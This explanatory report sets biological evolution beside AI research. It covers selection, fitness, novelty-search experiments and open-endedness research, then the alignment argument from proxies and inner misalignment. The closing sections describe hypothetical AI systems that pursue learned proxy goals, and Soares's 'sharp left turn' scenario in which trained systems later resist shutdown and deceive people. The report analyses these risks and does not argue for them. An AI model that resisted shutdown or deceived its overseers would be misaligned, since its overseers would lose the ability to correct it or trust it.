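# Biological evolution as an example in arguments about open-ended AI and AI misalignment

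## Natural selection, fitness and the two lessons drawn from them

Biological evolution is the change in the heritable traits of populations over generations. Its best-known mechanism is natural selection, in which variants that leave more offspring become more common. Charles Darwin set out this mechanism in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Over several billion years, evolution has produced all living species, including humans, from single-celled ancestors. It is the only known process that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch, so AI researchers often cite it as a precedent.

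Writers on AI disagree about what biological evolution is a precedent for. Researchers in open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new and increasingly complex things without a final goal, cite evolution as proof that such processes exist and can create a great deal. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, cite it as a warning that a system can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

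### Variation, inheritance and selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: (1) individuals in a population differ, (2) these differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment, and (3) parents' contribution to later generations correlates with that of their offspring. The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold.

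The peppered moth of Britain is a convenient example because whether a moth is dark or pale depends mostly on a single gene. One version of the gene makes the moth almost black, even if it is inherited from only one parent. Moths without it are pale and speckled. Dark moths became common in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the tree bark on which moths rest by day. They have declined quickly since about 1970, as the bark has become cleaner. The usual explanation is that birds find and eat whichever form stands out against the bark.

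The British biologist Michael Majerus tested this in a garden near Cambridge. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Over six years, Majerus released 4,864 moths at night into netting sleeves around branches. He removed the sleeves before dawn and presumed that birds had eaten any moth missing four hours after sunrise. He saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. Of 4,522 pale moths, 963 (21%) disappeared, compared with 100 (29%) of 342 dark moths. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%).

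A gap of that size compounds over generations. Cook and colleagues put the disadvantage of the dark form at 10 to 20% per generation. If 100 moths start in the local proportions of 2001, 12 dark and 88 pale, and each dark moth leaves 80% as many offspring as each pale one, the 12 dark moths contribute only as much as 9.6 pale ones. The dark share of the next generation is then 9.6 out of 97.6, or just under 10%. After six such generations it is about 3.5%. The share in traps near Cambridge fell faster, to 1% in 2007, though chance plays a larger part once a form is rare. The population became paler because pale moths left more offspring, without any individual moth changing colour.

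Most traits depend on many genes and vary by degrees, but they respond to selection in the same way. In 1977 a drought on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major left the medium ground finch with mostly large, hard seeds, which only birds with big beaks could crack. The Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches* gives the average beak depth as 9.2 mm before the drought, 9.9 mm among the survivors and about 9.7 mm in 1978, once the birds were breeding again. The new generation kept most but not all of the gain, as happens when a trait is only partly inherited. Heavy rain in 1983 brought back small, soft seeds, which made deep beaks a handicap. The review *Fluctuating selection* reports that selection had more or less undone the change within a few years.

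Under Lewontin's conditions, anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences can evolve, even if it has no genes and is not an organism. His examples include experiments in which strands of RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, multiplied in a test tube with the help of a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that hinders copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. Software can also meet Lewontin's conditions, which is why programmers can write programs that evolve.

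### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Fitness is the expected number of offspring, or gene copies, that an organism or variant leaves in later generations. The simplest measure for a trait is the ratio of descendants to original individuals, which *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* writes as N₁/N₀. For example, if 100 individuals with the trait leave 120 descendants on average, its fitness is 1.2.

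Fitness is defined by an organism's expected number of offspring, which can differ from the number it actually has. A robin may eat a well-camouflaged pale moth on the moth's first morning, before it leaves any offspring, but that moth was no less fit than other pale moths in the same wood. If fitness meant the actual number, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, an objection that critics have long raised against Darwin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a wide consensus among philosophers that the answer is to treat fitness as a tendency, like the fragility of a glass, which is real even if the glass never breaks.

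Counting one generation's offspring is also not always enough. Suppose that each generation lives for one year and reproduces once. Organisms of one type have two offspring each every year, while those of another type have one each and three each in alternate years. Both types average two, but in the fourth generation a single founder of the steady type has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 descendants and a founder of the variable type has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. Philosophers still disagree over a general formula that covers all such cases. The short definition is enough for this report, as long as it includes "later generations".

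Counting only an organism's own offspring also fails to explain why some animals help others at their own expense. Worker bees and ants that never reproduce are the extreme case. The British biologist William Hamilton explained such behavior in 1964 with inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Rubin stresses in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* that relatives count only insofar as the organism affected their reproduction. Nieces add to an aunt's inclusive fitness only if they exist because of her help, and any of her own offspring that she owes to the help of others are subtracted.

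From this follows Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping spreads when

rb − c > 0

where c is the number of offspring that the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has as a result, and r is the relatedness between them. For full siblings r is ½.

If a bird forgoes one chick of its own (c = 1) and so enables a full sibling (r = ½) to raise three more than it otherwise would have (b = 3), then rb − c = ½ × 3 − 1 = ½. This is above zero, so selection favours the help. Counting gene copies leads to the same conclusion. If the helper carries one copy of a rare gene for helping, its own chick would have had a ½ chance of inheriting the gene, so forgoing that chick loses half a copy on average. Each extra niece or nephew has a ¼ chance of carrying the gene, so three of them add three quarters of a copy on average. With b = 2, the gain would equal the loss. For a cousin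 (r = ⅛), the same help gives rb − c = ⅜ − 1 = −⅝, and b would have to exceed 8 for the gene to spread.

That simple reading treats r as the chance that two animals share a gene through common descent. Under Rubin's stricter definition, r measures how much more genetically alike the two are than members of the population in general. If every bird carries the gene, helping a sibling gives the gene no advantage over any rival version.

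The animals need not know any of this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) points out, a bird that feeds whatever chicks are in its nest will usually be feeding its own, and that is enough for the habit to spread. Cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Hamilton's rule predicts which genes will spread but doesn't specify what, if anything, the animals carrying them are trying to do.

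### Gradient descent, and search with an objective

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how training works. The weights start out random and the outputs are useless. After each attempt, an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable, and it repeats this billions of times.

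The usual procedure is gradient descent, and a network with a single weight is enough to show it. Let the network multiply its input by a weight w, and suppose that for the input 2 the right output is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2. Engineers commonly measure the error as the square of the difference, here (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error at this point is −16, which means that the error falls as w rises. The procedure therefore moves w against the slope by some small fraction of it, say 0.05:

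new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. A large network has billions of weights instead of one, and the training program calculates the slope for all of them at once.

Engineers can also train a network on a reward instead of an error, for instance a score that reflects whether people approved of its answer. The adjustments then make high-scoring answers more likely. In either case, the measure is part of the training procedure, and it may differ from the network's learned goal, which is what the finished network pursues.

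Gradient descent is a search in the sense that it moves through possible settings of the weights as it repeatedly changes them by a rule. It also has an objective, meaning a fixed measure or end state that the rules of a search steer it to reach or increase. Here the objective is low error or high reward.

Programs modelled on evolution can have an objective too. In a conventional evolutionary algorithm, a programmer who wants a simulated robot to walk starts with a population of random controllers, scores each one by how fast the robot moves, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) explain in *Open-endedness* that such an algorithm discards a variant that does not raise the score now, even if it is an early step towards something valuable, such as a precursor of wings. Their alternative, novelty search, drops the score and rewards a candidate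 for behaving differently from earlier ones.

### The two lessons

Stanley and colleagues, all computer scientists, treat life on Earth as a single run of one algorithm. A typical machine-learning program ends when it has solved its problem or got stuck, but evolution has run for billions of years and has produced photosynthesis, bird flight and the human mind. Its products also make further products possible. Giraffes, for example, could evolve only because there were already trees. They contrast this process with most AI research, which optimizes performance on set tasks. The contrast implies, though they do not quite say so, that none of evolution's products was a goal set in advance. They draw the lesson that search without a fixed goal can go on creating indefinitely and may be a route to general intelligence, perhaps even the only one.

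The alignment lesson starts from the behaviour of humans, as a product of natural selection. AI Frontiers summarizes the version in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Prehistoric humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection left them with a liking for the taste of sugar, and their descendants now make sucralose, which satisfies that liking but provides no energy. On this view, selection rewarded getting energy but produced creatures that want sweetness, and the mismatch became obvious only when humans gained enough control over their surroundings to act on their wants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Engineers can train a system on outward signs such as human approval, but the system may come to prefer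 something else, and this would become apparent only when it has more power than it had in training.

The two lessons seem to need incompatible descriptions of evolution. Open-endedness researchers treat it as the leading example of search without an objective. If leaving descendants was the objective all along, the variety of life looks more like the result of pursuing one goal for a very long time. The alignment argument treats fitness as evolution's objective, because the taste for sucralose can count as a failure only if there was an objective to miss. Open-endedness researchers use the human mind as an example of something that no goal called for, while the alignment argument uses it as an example of something that failed to adopt the goal it was selected under. The extent of the conflict depends on whether fitness is an objective in the sense in which low error is one for gradient descent.

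## The case that evolution shows what search without a goal can create

Most of the case that evolution shows what search without a goal can create comes from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists at the University of Central Florida. They wanted to know why evolutionary algorithms never produce anything as complex as a living organism, and concluded that much of the trouble was that programmers give these algorithms a goal. Their main evidence was that evolution produced every species without aiming at any of them. They also ran experiments in which simulated robots solved a task more often when the program took no account of the task.

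### Deception and stepping stones

A conventional evolutionary algorithm usually scores each candidate by estimating how close it has come to the goal. Programmers call this score a fitness function, but it determines how many copies a candidate leaves, whereas biological fitness measures that number. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that such a score becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. Most ambitious objectives, they write, "do not illuminate a path to themselves".

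Search guided by an objective can fail because of deception, where improving on the objective leads away from reaching it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they must first push their fingers further in, which a score for progress towards freedom would penalise. The same thing happens when a simulated robot has to learn to walk. At first every candidate falls over, so a program that rewards distance picks the robots that fall furthest forward, even though getting better at falling does not lead to walking.

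Lehman and Stanley loosely define a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This makes "deceptive" almost a synonym for "hard", so the claim that ambitious objectives are deceptive needs separate support. They support it by pointing to stepping stones, the intermediate forms that lead to later ones without resembling them.

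Lehman and Stanley point out that humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors. If a breeder had started with those worms and kept the most humanlike ones in every generation, their outward likeness to humans would not have shown which lines would lead to vertebrates. The breeder would have been selecting for random variation or for some superficial similarity that led nowhere. Reaching a distant goal takes many such steps, and scoring by resemblance to the goal can fail at any of them. Lehman and Stanley cite the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon.

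Programmers can try to remedy this by shielding unusual candidates from competition with the leaders, pursuing several objectives at once, or setting two populations against each other so that each keeps making the other's problem harder. Lehman and Stanley reply that all of these can still fail if the underlying score steers the search in the wrong direction, and that competing populations often settle into a mediocre stalemate or cycle through the same strategies. Training on a series of increasingly difficult tasks works better, but the programmer has to know the stepping stones beforehand.

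### What evolution contributes to the argument

In Lehman and Stanley's account, evolution is a search that avoids this problem because it has no final organism as its target, whereas an evolutionary algorithm normally has one or a few targets in the space of possible designs.

Lehman and Stanley answer the objection that evolution does have a goal, reproduction, by pointing out that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells. In good conditions the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so one cell could in principle have more than 16 million descendants after eight hours. An elephant has one calf after a pregnancy of nearly two years. If evolution were a search for fast reproduction, the change from microbes to elephants would have been a long decline. Lehman and Stanley suggest that complexity came mostly from organisms finding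 new niches, or ways to make a living, and they cite biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection explains complexity.

The comparison shows that evolution has not steadily raised the speed of reproduction. It is weaker evidence that complexity reduced fitness, because elephants compete mainly with other elephants, and a larger elephant may leave more descendants than its smaller neighbours even though both breed slowly. Lehman and Stanley can accept this and keep their main point, because the requirement to leave descendants does not specify that trunks or elephants should evolve.

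They also argue that any single fixed goal would end innovation, because the search either gets stuck on the way, if the goal is deceptive, or reaches the goal and stops. This argument works for goals that a search can complete, such as reaching the exit of a maze, but it does not obviously work for a goal like "leave more descendants than your rivals", which no organism ever finishes.

Human culture is their other example. Mathematics, art and technology have no final theory, masterpiece or machine that everyone works towards. Individual mathematicians and engineers have goals, but these differ and often conflict, and people build on whatever others have found.

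### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008) turned the idea into an algorithm, novelty search, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. If nobody can identify the stepping stones in advance, a program can still keep whatever is new, and some of the new things will turn out to be stepping stones. Novelty search changes only the score in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

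The programmer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the two coordinates of the place where it stops. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It then compares each new behaviour with the archive and with the current population, finds the k most similar ones, and takes the average distance to them:

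ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and ρ is its novelty. If k is 3 and a robot stops 2, 4 and 6 units from the three nearest earlier stopping places, its novelty is 4. Another robot that stops in a popular corner, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 1. The program lets the first robot reproduce because its score is higher, even if the second is much closer to the exit. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 in their maze experiments.

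Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search is more efficient than trying everything until something works. First, many different controllers lead to the same behaviour, because a robot can only stop where the walls allow. Second, NEAT, the method they use to evolve neural networks, begins with very small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in only a limited number of simple ways. Once the archive contains those, a candidate has to stay upright for a while to score well.

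Critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes a region of the search space where the programmer wants the search to go, while novelty does not favour any region. For example, the first robot to stop in a corner gets a high score, but the hundredth gets almost nothing. The distinction holds if an objective has to be a fixed measure or end state, but the program still selects for a score.

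### Mazes and walking robots

In the 2008 experiment, a neural network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The robot had 400 time steps to get through a maze. Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that came close to the goal. In the harder maze, the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there.

They compared three versions of NEAT with the same settings. One rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, one rewarded them for stopping in novel places, and one, as a control, selected robots at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze, and a run could test up to 250,000 robots. In 2011 they added a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls and ran each of the two main methods on it 100 times.

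| Reward | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze without two outer walls solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search tested 18,274 robots on average before finding a solution, while objective-based search tested 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also solved the medium maze with smaller networks, which had about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for objective-based search.

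Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it shows how badly an objective can mislead a search but not how often this happens. The 360 mazes in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* are a fairer sample because a program generated them at random. The candidates were short programs built from commands such as "turn left" and "move forward", and each of the three methods had ten runs on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the others, and it kept its lead as the mazes became more complex. But all three did worse as the path to the goal became longer, and none reliably solved more than a few mazes whose shortest path was over 80 squares. Lehman and Stanley take this as tentative evidence that some specific goals are out of reach for any search that starts from scratch, including novelty search.

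Novelty search did much worse in a maze without outer walls. A robot there can score well by leaving the maze in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search solved this maze in five of 100 runs, not significantly better than the two for objective-based search. In the closed maze, the walls had narrowed the search, as an objective usually does.

The choice of behaviour description might also have smuggled the goal back in. Lehman and Stanley described robots by their stopping places because the task was to reach a place. They tested how much this mattered on the hard maze:

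- With 200 points along each robot's path in place of the last one, which makes 400 numbers per robot, novelty search did about as well as before.
- With the maze divided into a four-by-four grid, so that the program could tell only 16 behaviours apart, it still found solutions but needed about three times as many robots.
- With nothing but the robot's distance from the goal as the description, it solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of the maze can be equally far from the goal, and the program then treated them as the same.

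The result therefore does not depend on a perfectly chosen description, but a bad one can hide the stepping stones.

Walking was a harder test. Lehman and Stanley simulated a two-legged robot whose network sensed only whether each foot was touching the ground. They gave it none of the usual help, such as a requirement that the two legs move symmetrically. Each robot had 15 simulated seconds. One version of the program rewarded the distance the robot covered, and the other rewarded novelty in its position, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs of each version, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for the objective-based search. Distances varied widely (the standard deviation for novelty search was 2.57 metres). The best single robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the objective-based search.

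Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". It does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find a rough answer that an objective-based method can then improve. They also write that there is no evidence that natural evolution is explicitly a search for novelty. In their view, evolution resembles a passive version, in which any variant that meets a minimal criterion, such as surviving long enough to reproduce, may continue. Their experiments therefore support the claim that dropping the goal sometimes helps a search, but do not directly test the analogy to evolution.

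### Picbreeder

Picbreeder is a website where people breed pictures, and the site as a whole has no goal. It stores each picture as a combination of mathematical functions and offers slightly altered versions of it. The user picks favourites to breed from. Users can publish the results, and others can continue from any published picture. Most do, since published pictures are more interesting than random ones.

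Picbreeder's users have bred recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. Because the site keeps every picture's ancestry, Lehman and Stanley could trace how these came about. In most cases, the close ancestors of a complex picture did not look like what it came to depict. Users had picked the forerunners of a car, for example, for some other visual quality. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of picture often failed and complained about it. Biologists call a comparable shift exaptation. Feathers, for instance, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew.

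In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley tried to breed existing Picbreeder pictures again, using the site's algorithm and mathematical encoding but with the finished picture as the target. Lehman and Stanley report that the program could not do this effectively. This is stronger evidence than the users' frustration, because Picbreeder had already produced each picture from a random start. The encoding could represent the picture and a path to it existed, so the failure had to come from using the picture as a target.

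The experiment is not conclusive, because a program has to measure resemblance somehow, and a better measure might have worked. Calling Picbreeder a search without goals is also a stretch. The site has no shared goal set in advance, but people with tastes make every choice, and they know what a face looks like and will notice one when it begins to appear. In this respect, Picbreeder is more like the history of art than biological evolution.

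Stanley and Lehman presented the argument to a general audience in the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), which applies it to science funding, schools and personal ambitions. They describe how Stanley bred a picture of a car on Picbreeder without looking for one, starting from a picture of an alien's face whose eyes became the wheels.

They had already accepted in 2011 that search may face an uncomfortable trade-off. People can push it towards a specific goal that is not too ambitious, or let it discover many interesting things that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody wanted. On this account, evolution could create so much because it did not have to meet a specification.

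### From existence proof to fastest route

Stanley and colleagues brought the argument to AI in 2017. They treat evolution as an existence proof, and to argue for a research programme they add the conjecture that the process that produced the human brain may be much easier to describe than the brain itself, which has trillions of connections, so engineers might do better to build the process. They also see no reason why life on Earth should be the only form such a process can take, just as birds are not the only things that can fly.

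They do not claim to have built such a process. Novelty search, they write, stops producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many places to go in a maze and so many sensible ways to walk. A fully open-ended system would have to invent new problems as well as new solutions. They also concede that the "never" in their phrase "never-ending algorithm" is a strong word for a span of several billion years.

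Stanley and colleagues also touch on alignment, drawing a hopeful conclusion from the same history that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. They suggest that because open-ended evolution gave humans their values, it may be easier to find the conditions under which good values evolve than to define those values mathematically. One way to try would be to create an artificial world in which gentle cooperation flourishes.

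In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune made the programme more specific by proposing an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn to produce general AI by itself. In the usual approach, researchers design the parts of an intelligent system by hand and hope to combine them later. Clune's algorithm would have to discover network designs and the methods by which the networks learn, and generate the environments in which they learn. POET, a program Clune helped to write that invents its own obstacle courses, is an early attempt at generating environments. For Clune, evolution shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence, because it has done so once. He argued separately that his approach might also be the fastest, because learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning, though he thought either approach might produce general AI first.

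Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a stronger claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They argue that any AI that surpasses humans across the board must be open-ended, because it has to keep producing things that are new to people and that people can still learn from. This conclusion follows from their definitions of "superhuman" and "open-ended", so evolution could at most illustrate it. The argument doesn't show that open-endedness is enough for superhuman AI, since a system could be open-ended without being intelligent, as evolution is.

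By 2026 the programme had a company behind it. Recursive Superintelligence, which calls itself Recursive, came out of secrecy on 13 May with $650 million in funding, The Next Web (2026) reported. Clune describes himself as a co-founder in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, and The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* names Tim Rocktäschel, one of Hughes's co-authors, as another. The company plans to build AI that improves AI, and then to apply the method to the other sciences.

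On its website, Recursive credits human intelligence to Darwinian and cultural evolution. It describes both as processes that grow an archive of "interestingly different" discoveries, each building on earlier ones. It then makes a stronger claim than Stanley and colleagues had: "They have no ceiling and keep innovating forever." Several billion years of new species are good evidence that evolution does not run out quickly, but they cannot show that it has no ceiling, because a process with a very high ceiling could have produced the same record. Even if natural evolution had no limit, a software version might, and the best one Lehman and Stanley could build ran out of new things in days.

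Recursive also claims that "the fastest path to superintelligence will be realized by AI that recursively improves itself" using open-ended algorithms. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. Clune wrote in 2019 that this approach might be the fastest, but the company says it will be. Its reason is again that hand-designed methods tend to give way to automated ones as computing power and data grow. Evolution doesn't show that the approach is fastest, because it took billions of years to get from the first cells to humans and there is no other process to compare its speed with.

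The company's aim is also in tension with the argument it came from. Superintelligence is among the most ambitious objectives possible, and Lehman and Stanley suggested in 2011 that it may be impossible to reach our most ambitious objectives by deliberately searching for them. Recursive could answer that it is aiming only at an open-ended process, and expects superintelligence to emerge from it as human intelligence emerged from evolution. But the trade-off would then apply to everything else that emerged, and the founders would have little control over it.

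In announcing a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, the Tokyo company Sakana AI writes that biological evolution "innovates endlessly by building upon past discoveries" and that the company's own systems must do likewise. Its earlier projects include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The company also says that human cognition arose under strict resource constraints, and takes this as a model for AI that improves itself with modest computing power. It wants the most sample-efficient method, the one that learns from the fewest trials, and cites its own program that solved difficult optimization problems with only 150 samples.

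Evolution is a poor precedent for efficient search. Organisms have to use energy sparingly, and a human brain uses very little for what it does, but the search that produced the brain took a vast number of trials, one for every organism that lived along the way. Even a change as small as the peppered moth's shift in color took decades and the deaths of a great many moths.

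## The case that evolution shows optimizers do not pass on their goals

The alignment lesson that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. The idea began as advice on how to explain human behaviour, and over about thirty years it became a reason for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone.

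### Organisms as executors of adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out the adaptations they have inherited and do not work out what would maximise their fitness. Selection on past generations produced the mechanisms that drive a living person's behaviour, which often, but not always, raises fitness.

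Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. A researcher who thinks that people maximise fitness would ask how the salt helps her have more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what makes people like salt, and how well that liking matched the body's needs and the salt supply in the Pleistocene, the long period before farming. The liking can have an evolutionary explanation even if the salt on these eggs doesn't benefit her.

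They accepted that some of these mechanisms work by pursuing goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. But they doubted that any brain or computer could work by pursuing the goal of maximising its fitness, because an animal cannot see, smell or feel how many descendants an action will bring. Some of their colleagues disagreed and saw people as closer to fitness-maximisers.

Yudkowsky borrowed their phrase for a blog post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), in which he compared taste buds with a screwdriver. The designer means the screwdriver to turn screws, but that purpose exists only in the designer's head, so the tool doesn't change shape when someone uses it on the wrong kind of screw. Taste buds have no designer, only a history in which ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children. Yudkowsky and Grognor point out in *Adaptation Executors* that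 if taste buds did pursue fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to prefer lettuce to cheeseburgers.

The 2007 post is about people and chocolate and does not mention AI. But it distinguishes the cause of a trait from what an organism with that trait wants, and the later argument depends on this distinction.

### Sweetness, energy and sucralose

A simplified version of Yudkowsky and Soares's sugar example shows why selection could leave people wanting sweetness, although energy was what mattered.

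Suppose a group of foragers can eat honey, berries or leaves, which contain roughly 300, 55 and 20 calories per 100 grams. Among these foods, the sweeter ones contain more energy. One type of forager always picks the sweetest food available. Another can sense energy and picks the food with the most. Both types make the same choice at every meal. A third type eats whatever is nearest and so gets less energy.

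Suppose the extra energy lets sweetness-seekers and energy-seekers leave 3% more offspring than the third type. The advantage compounds, as it did for the pale moths, and either type, starting as one forager in 100, will make up almost 99% of the group after 300 generations. If both types are present, selection favours neither, since they eat the same food and leave the same number of offspring. Chance may decide between them, or sweetness-seekers may spread because a sugar receptor on the tongue is much simpler for a body to build than a sense for energy.

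Sweetness is a proxy, something an organism pursues because it accompanied the selected outcome in the past. The proxy fails under distribution shift, a change between the conditions of ancestral life (or of an AI's training) and those that come later. If a drink sweetened with sucralose is added to the menu, the sweetness-seeker picks it and the energy-seeker does not. They always had different goals, but at every earlier meal those goals led to the same choice.

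Diet soda is good evidence that people want the taste for its own sake, but weak evidence that the mismatch does any harm, because someone who already eats too much may be more likely to leave descendants if they drink it. Yudkowsky's chocolate example is more relevant because he argues that the craving leads to getting fat, fewer dates and so fewer children, though he offers no data for this. Contraception more directly separates what evolution selected for from what people want.

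### The measure and the learned goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turned the observation about organisms into a theory of machine learning. They distinguish what a system was shaped to do from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer compared possible shapes and picked one that worked, but the cap itself has no goal. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well on a standard it holds. On their account, most organisms, such as plants, run on fixed responses, while humans also search for ways to get what they want.

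Training can therefore involve two optimizers, the training procedure and the system that it produces. Hubinger and colleagues call the measure used in training the base objective, and the learned goal the mesa-objective, after a Greek word for "below". A difference between the two is inner misalignment. They write the relation in two lines:

θ* = the θ that maximises the average of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the behaviour π that maximises the average of O_mesa(π | θ)

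Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for its behaviour, O_base for the score on the training measure and O_mesa for the score on the learned goal. In the first line, training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the training measure. In the second, the network behaves in whatever way best serves its learned goal. The learned goal does not appear in the first line, so training can affect it only through behaviour, and two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

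Their maze example has the same structure as the foragers' meals. An AI agent gets one point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things therefore score equally in training. In a later maze with blue doors and another object that is red, the first agent goes to a door and the second goes to the red object.

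More varied training would separate these two goals, but variety doesn't always help. In another example, the reward depends on a lamp, which turns on only when the agent presses a button and ten seconds pass. The delay lets the agent work out that the reward comes from the light. Even so, an agent that loves pressing buttons and one that loves light will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot favour one over the other.

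This leaves open why training should produce a system with a goal at all, when fixed responses might do. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a simple model of a process that has a limited amount of design effort, P, to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different response. The process can divide the effort among ready-made responses, or it can spend part of it, f(x), on a planner that contributes x units of effort in whatever situation it meets:

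effort per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Let P be 1,000, and suppose each unit of planning ability takes 10 of it. With five situations, putting all of P into ready-made responses gives each situation 200 units, while putting it all into the planner gives each 100. With 100 situations, ready-made responses get only 10 units each, but the planner still gives each situation 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions, but it helps show why a varied world might favour animals that plan over organisms that only react.

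They also have reasons to expect a planner's goal to be a proxy. Pursuing the training measure directly takes a lot of calculation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids stubbing its toe. Training that proceeds in small improvements may also reach proxies first, because a planner that pursues the training measure needs all the abilities it would need to pursue the proxies, and must also understand how the proxies lead to that measure.

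Another reason is that proxies take less information to specify. Genes for disliking pain can be simple because the body already registers pain. Genes for wanting to spread one's genes would have needed to build in the concept of a gene, because early humans had no way to learn it from experience. Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ from evolution here. A language model can learn a good deal about what its makers want from human writing, so this reason applies less to AI than the others do.

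### The sharp left turn

Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that learning what it was optimised for would not make a system adopt that as its goal. Apes could not have eaten for the sake of their genes, because they could not reason about genes. Modern humans can, but they still eat for pleasure and object when told to calculate their genetic fitness instead. He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their desires with fitness maximisation.

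Soares predicts from this that an AI system will at some point become able to do well in situations very different from its training, just as humans landed on the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this the sharp left turn and expects the system to keep its abilities through it but lose its good behaviour. He imagines a company that trains its systems in video games to let certain characters shut them down. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the systems still predict the world accurately, but they now try to avoid shutdown and deceive people where that is useful.

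His explanation for the difference does not depend on evolution. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, much as a child can learn the same arithmetic by counting apples or pebbles. Training on almost any hard task therefore pushes a system towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals, since a competent reasoner could have almost any goal. Being switched off would usually make that goal harder to achieve.

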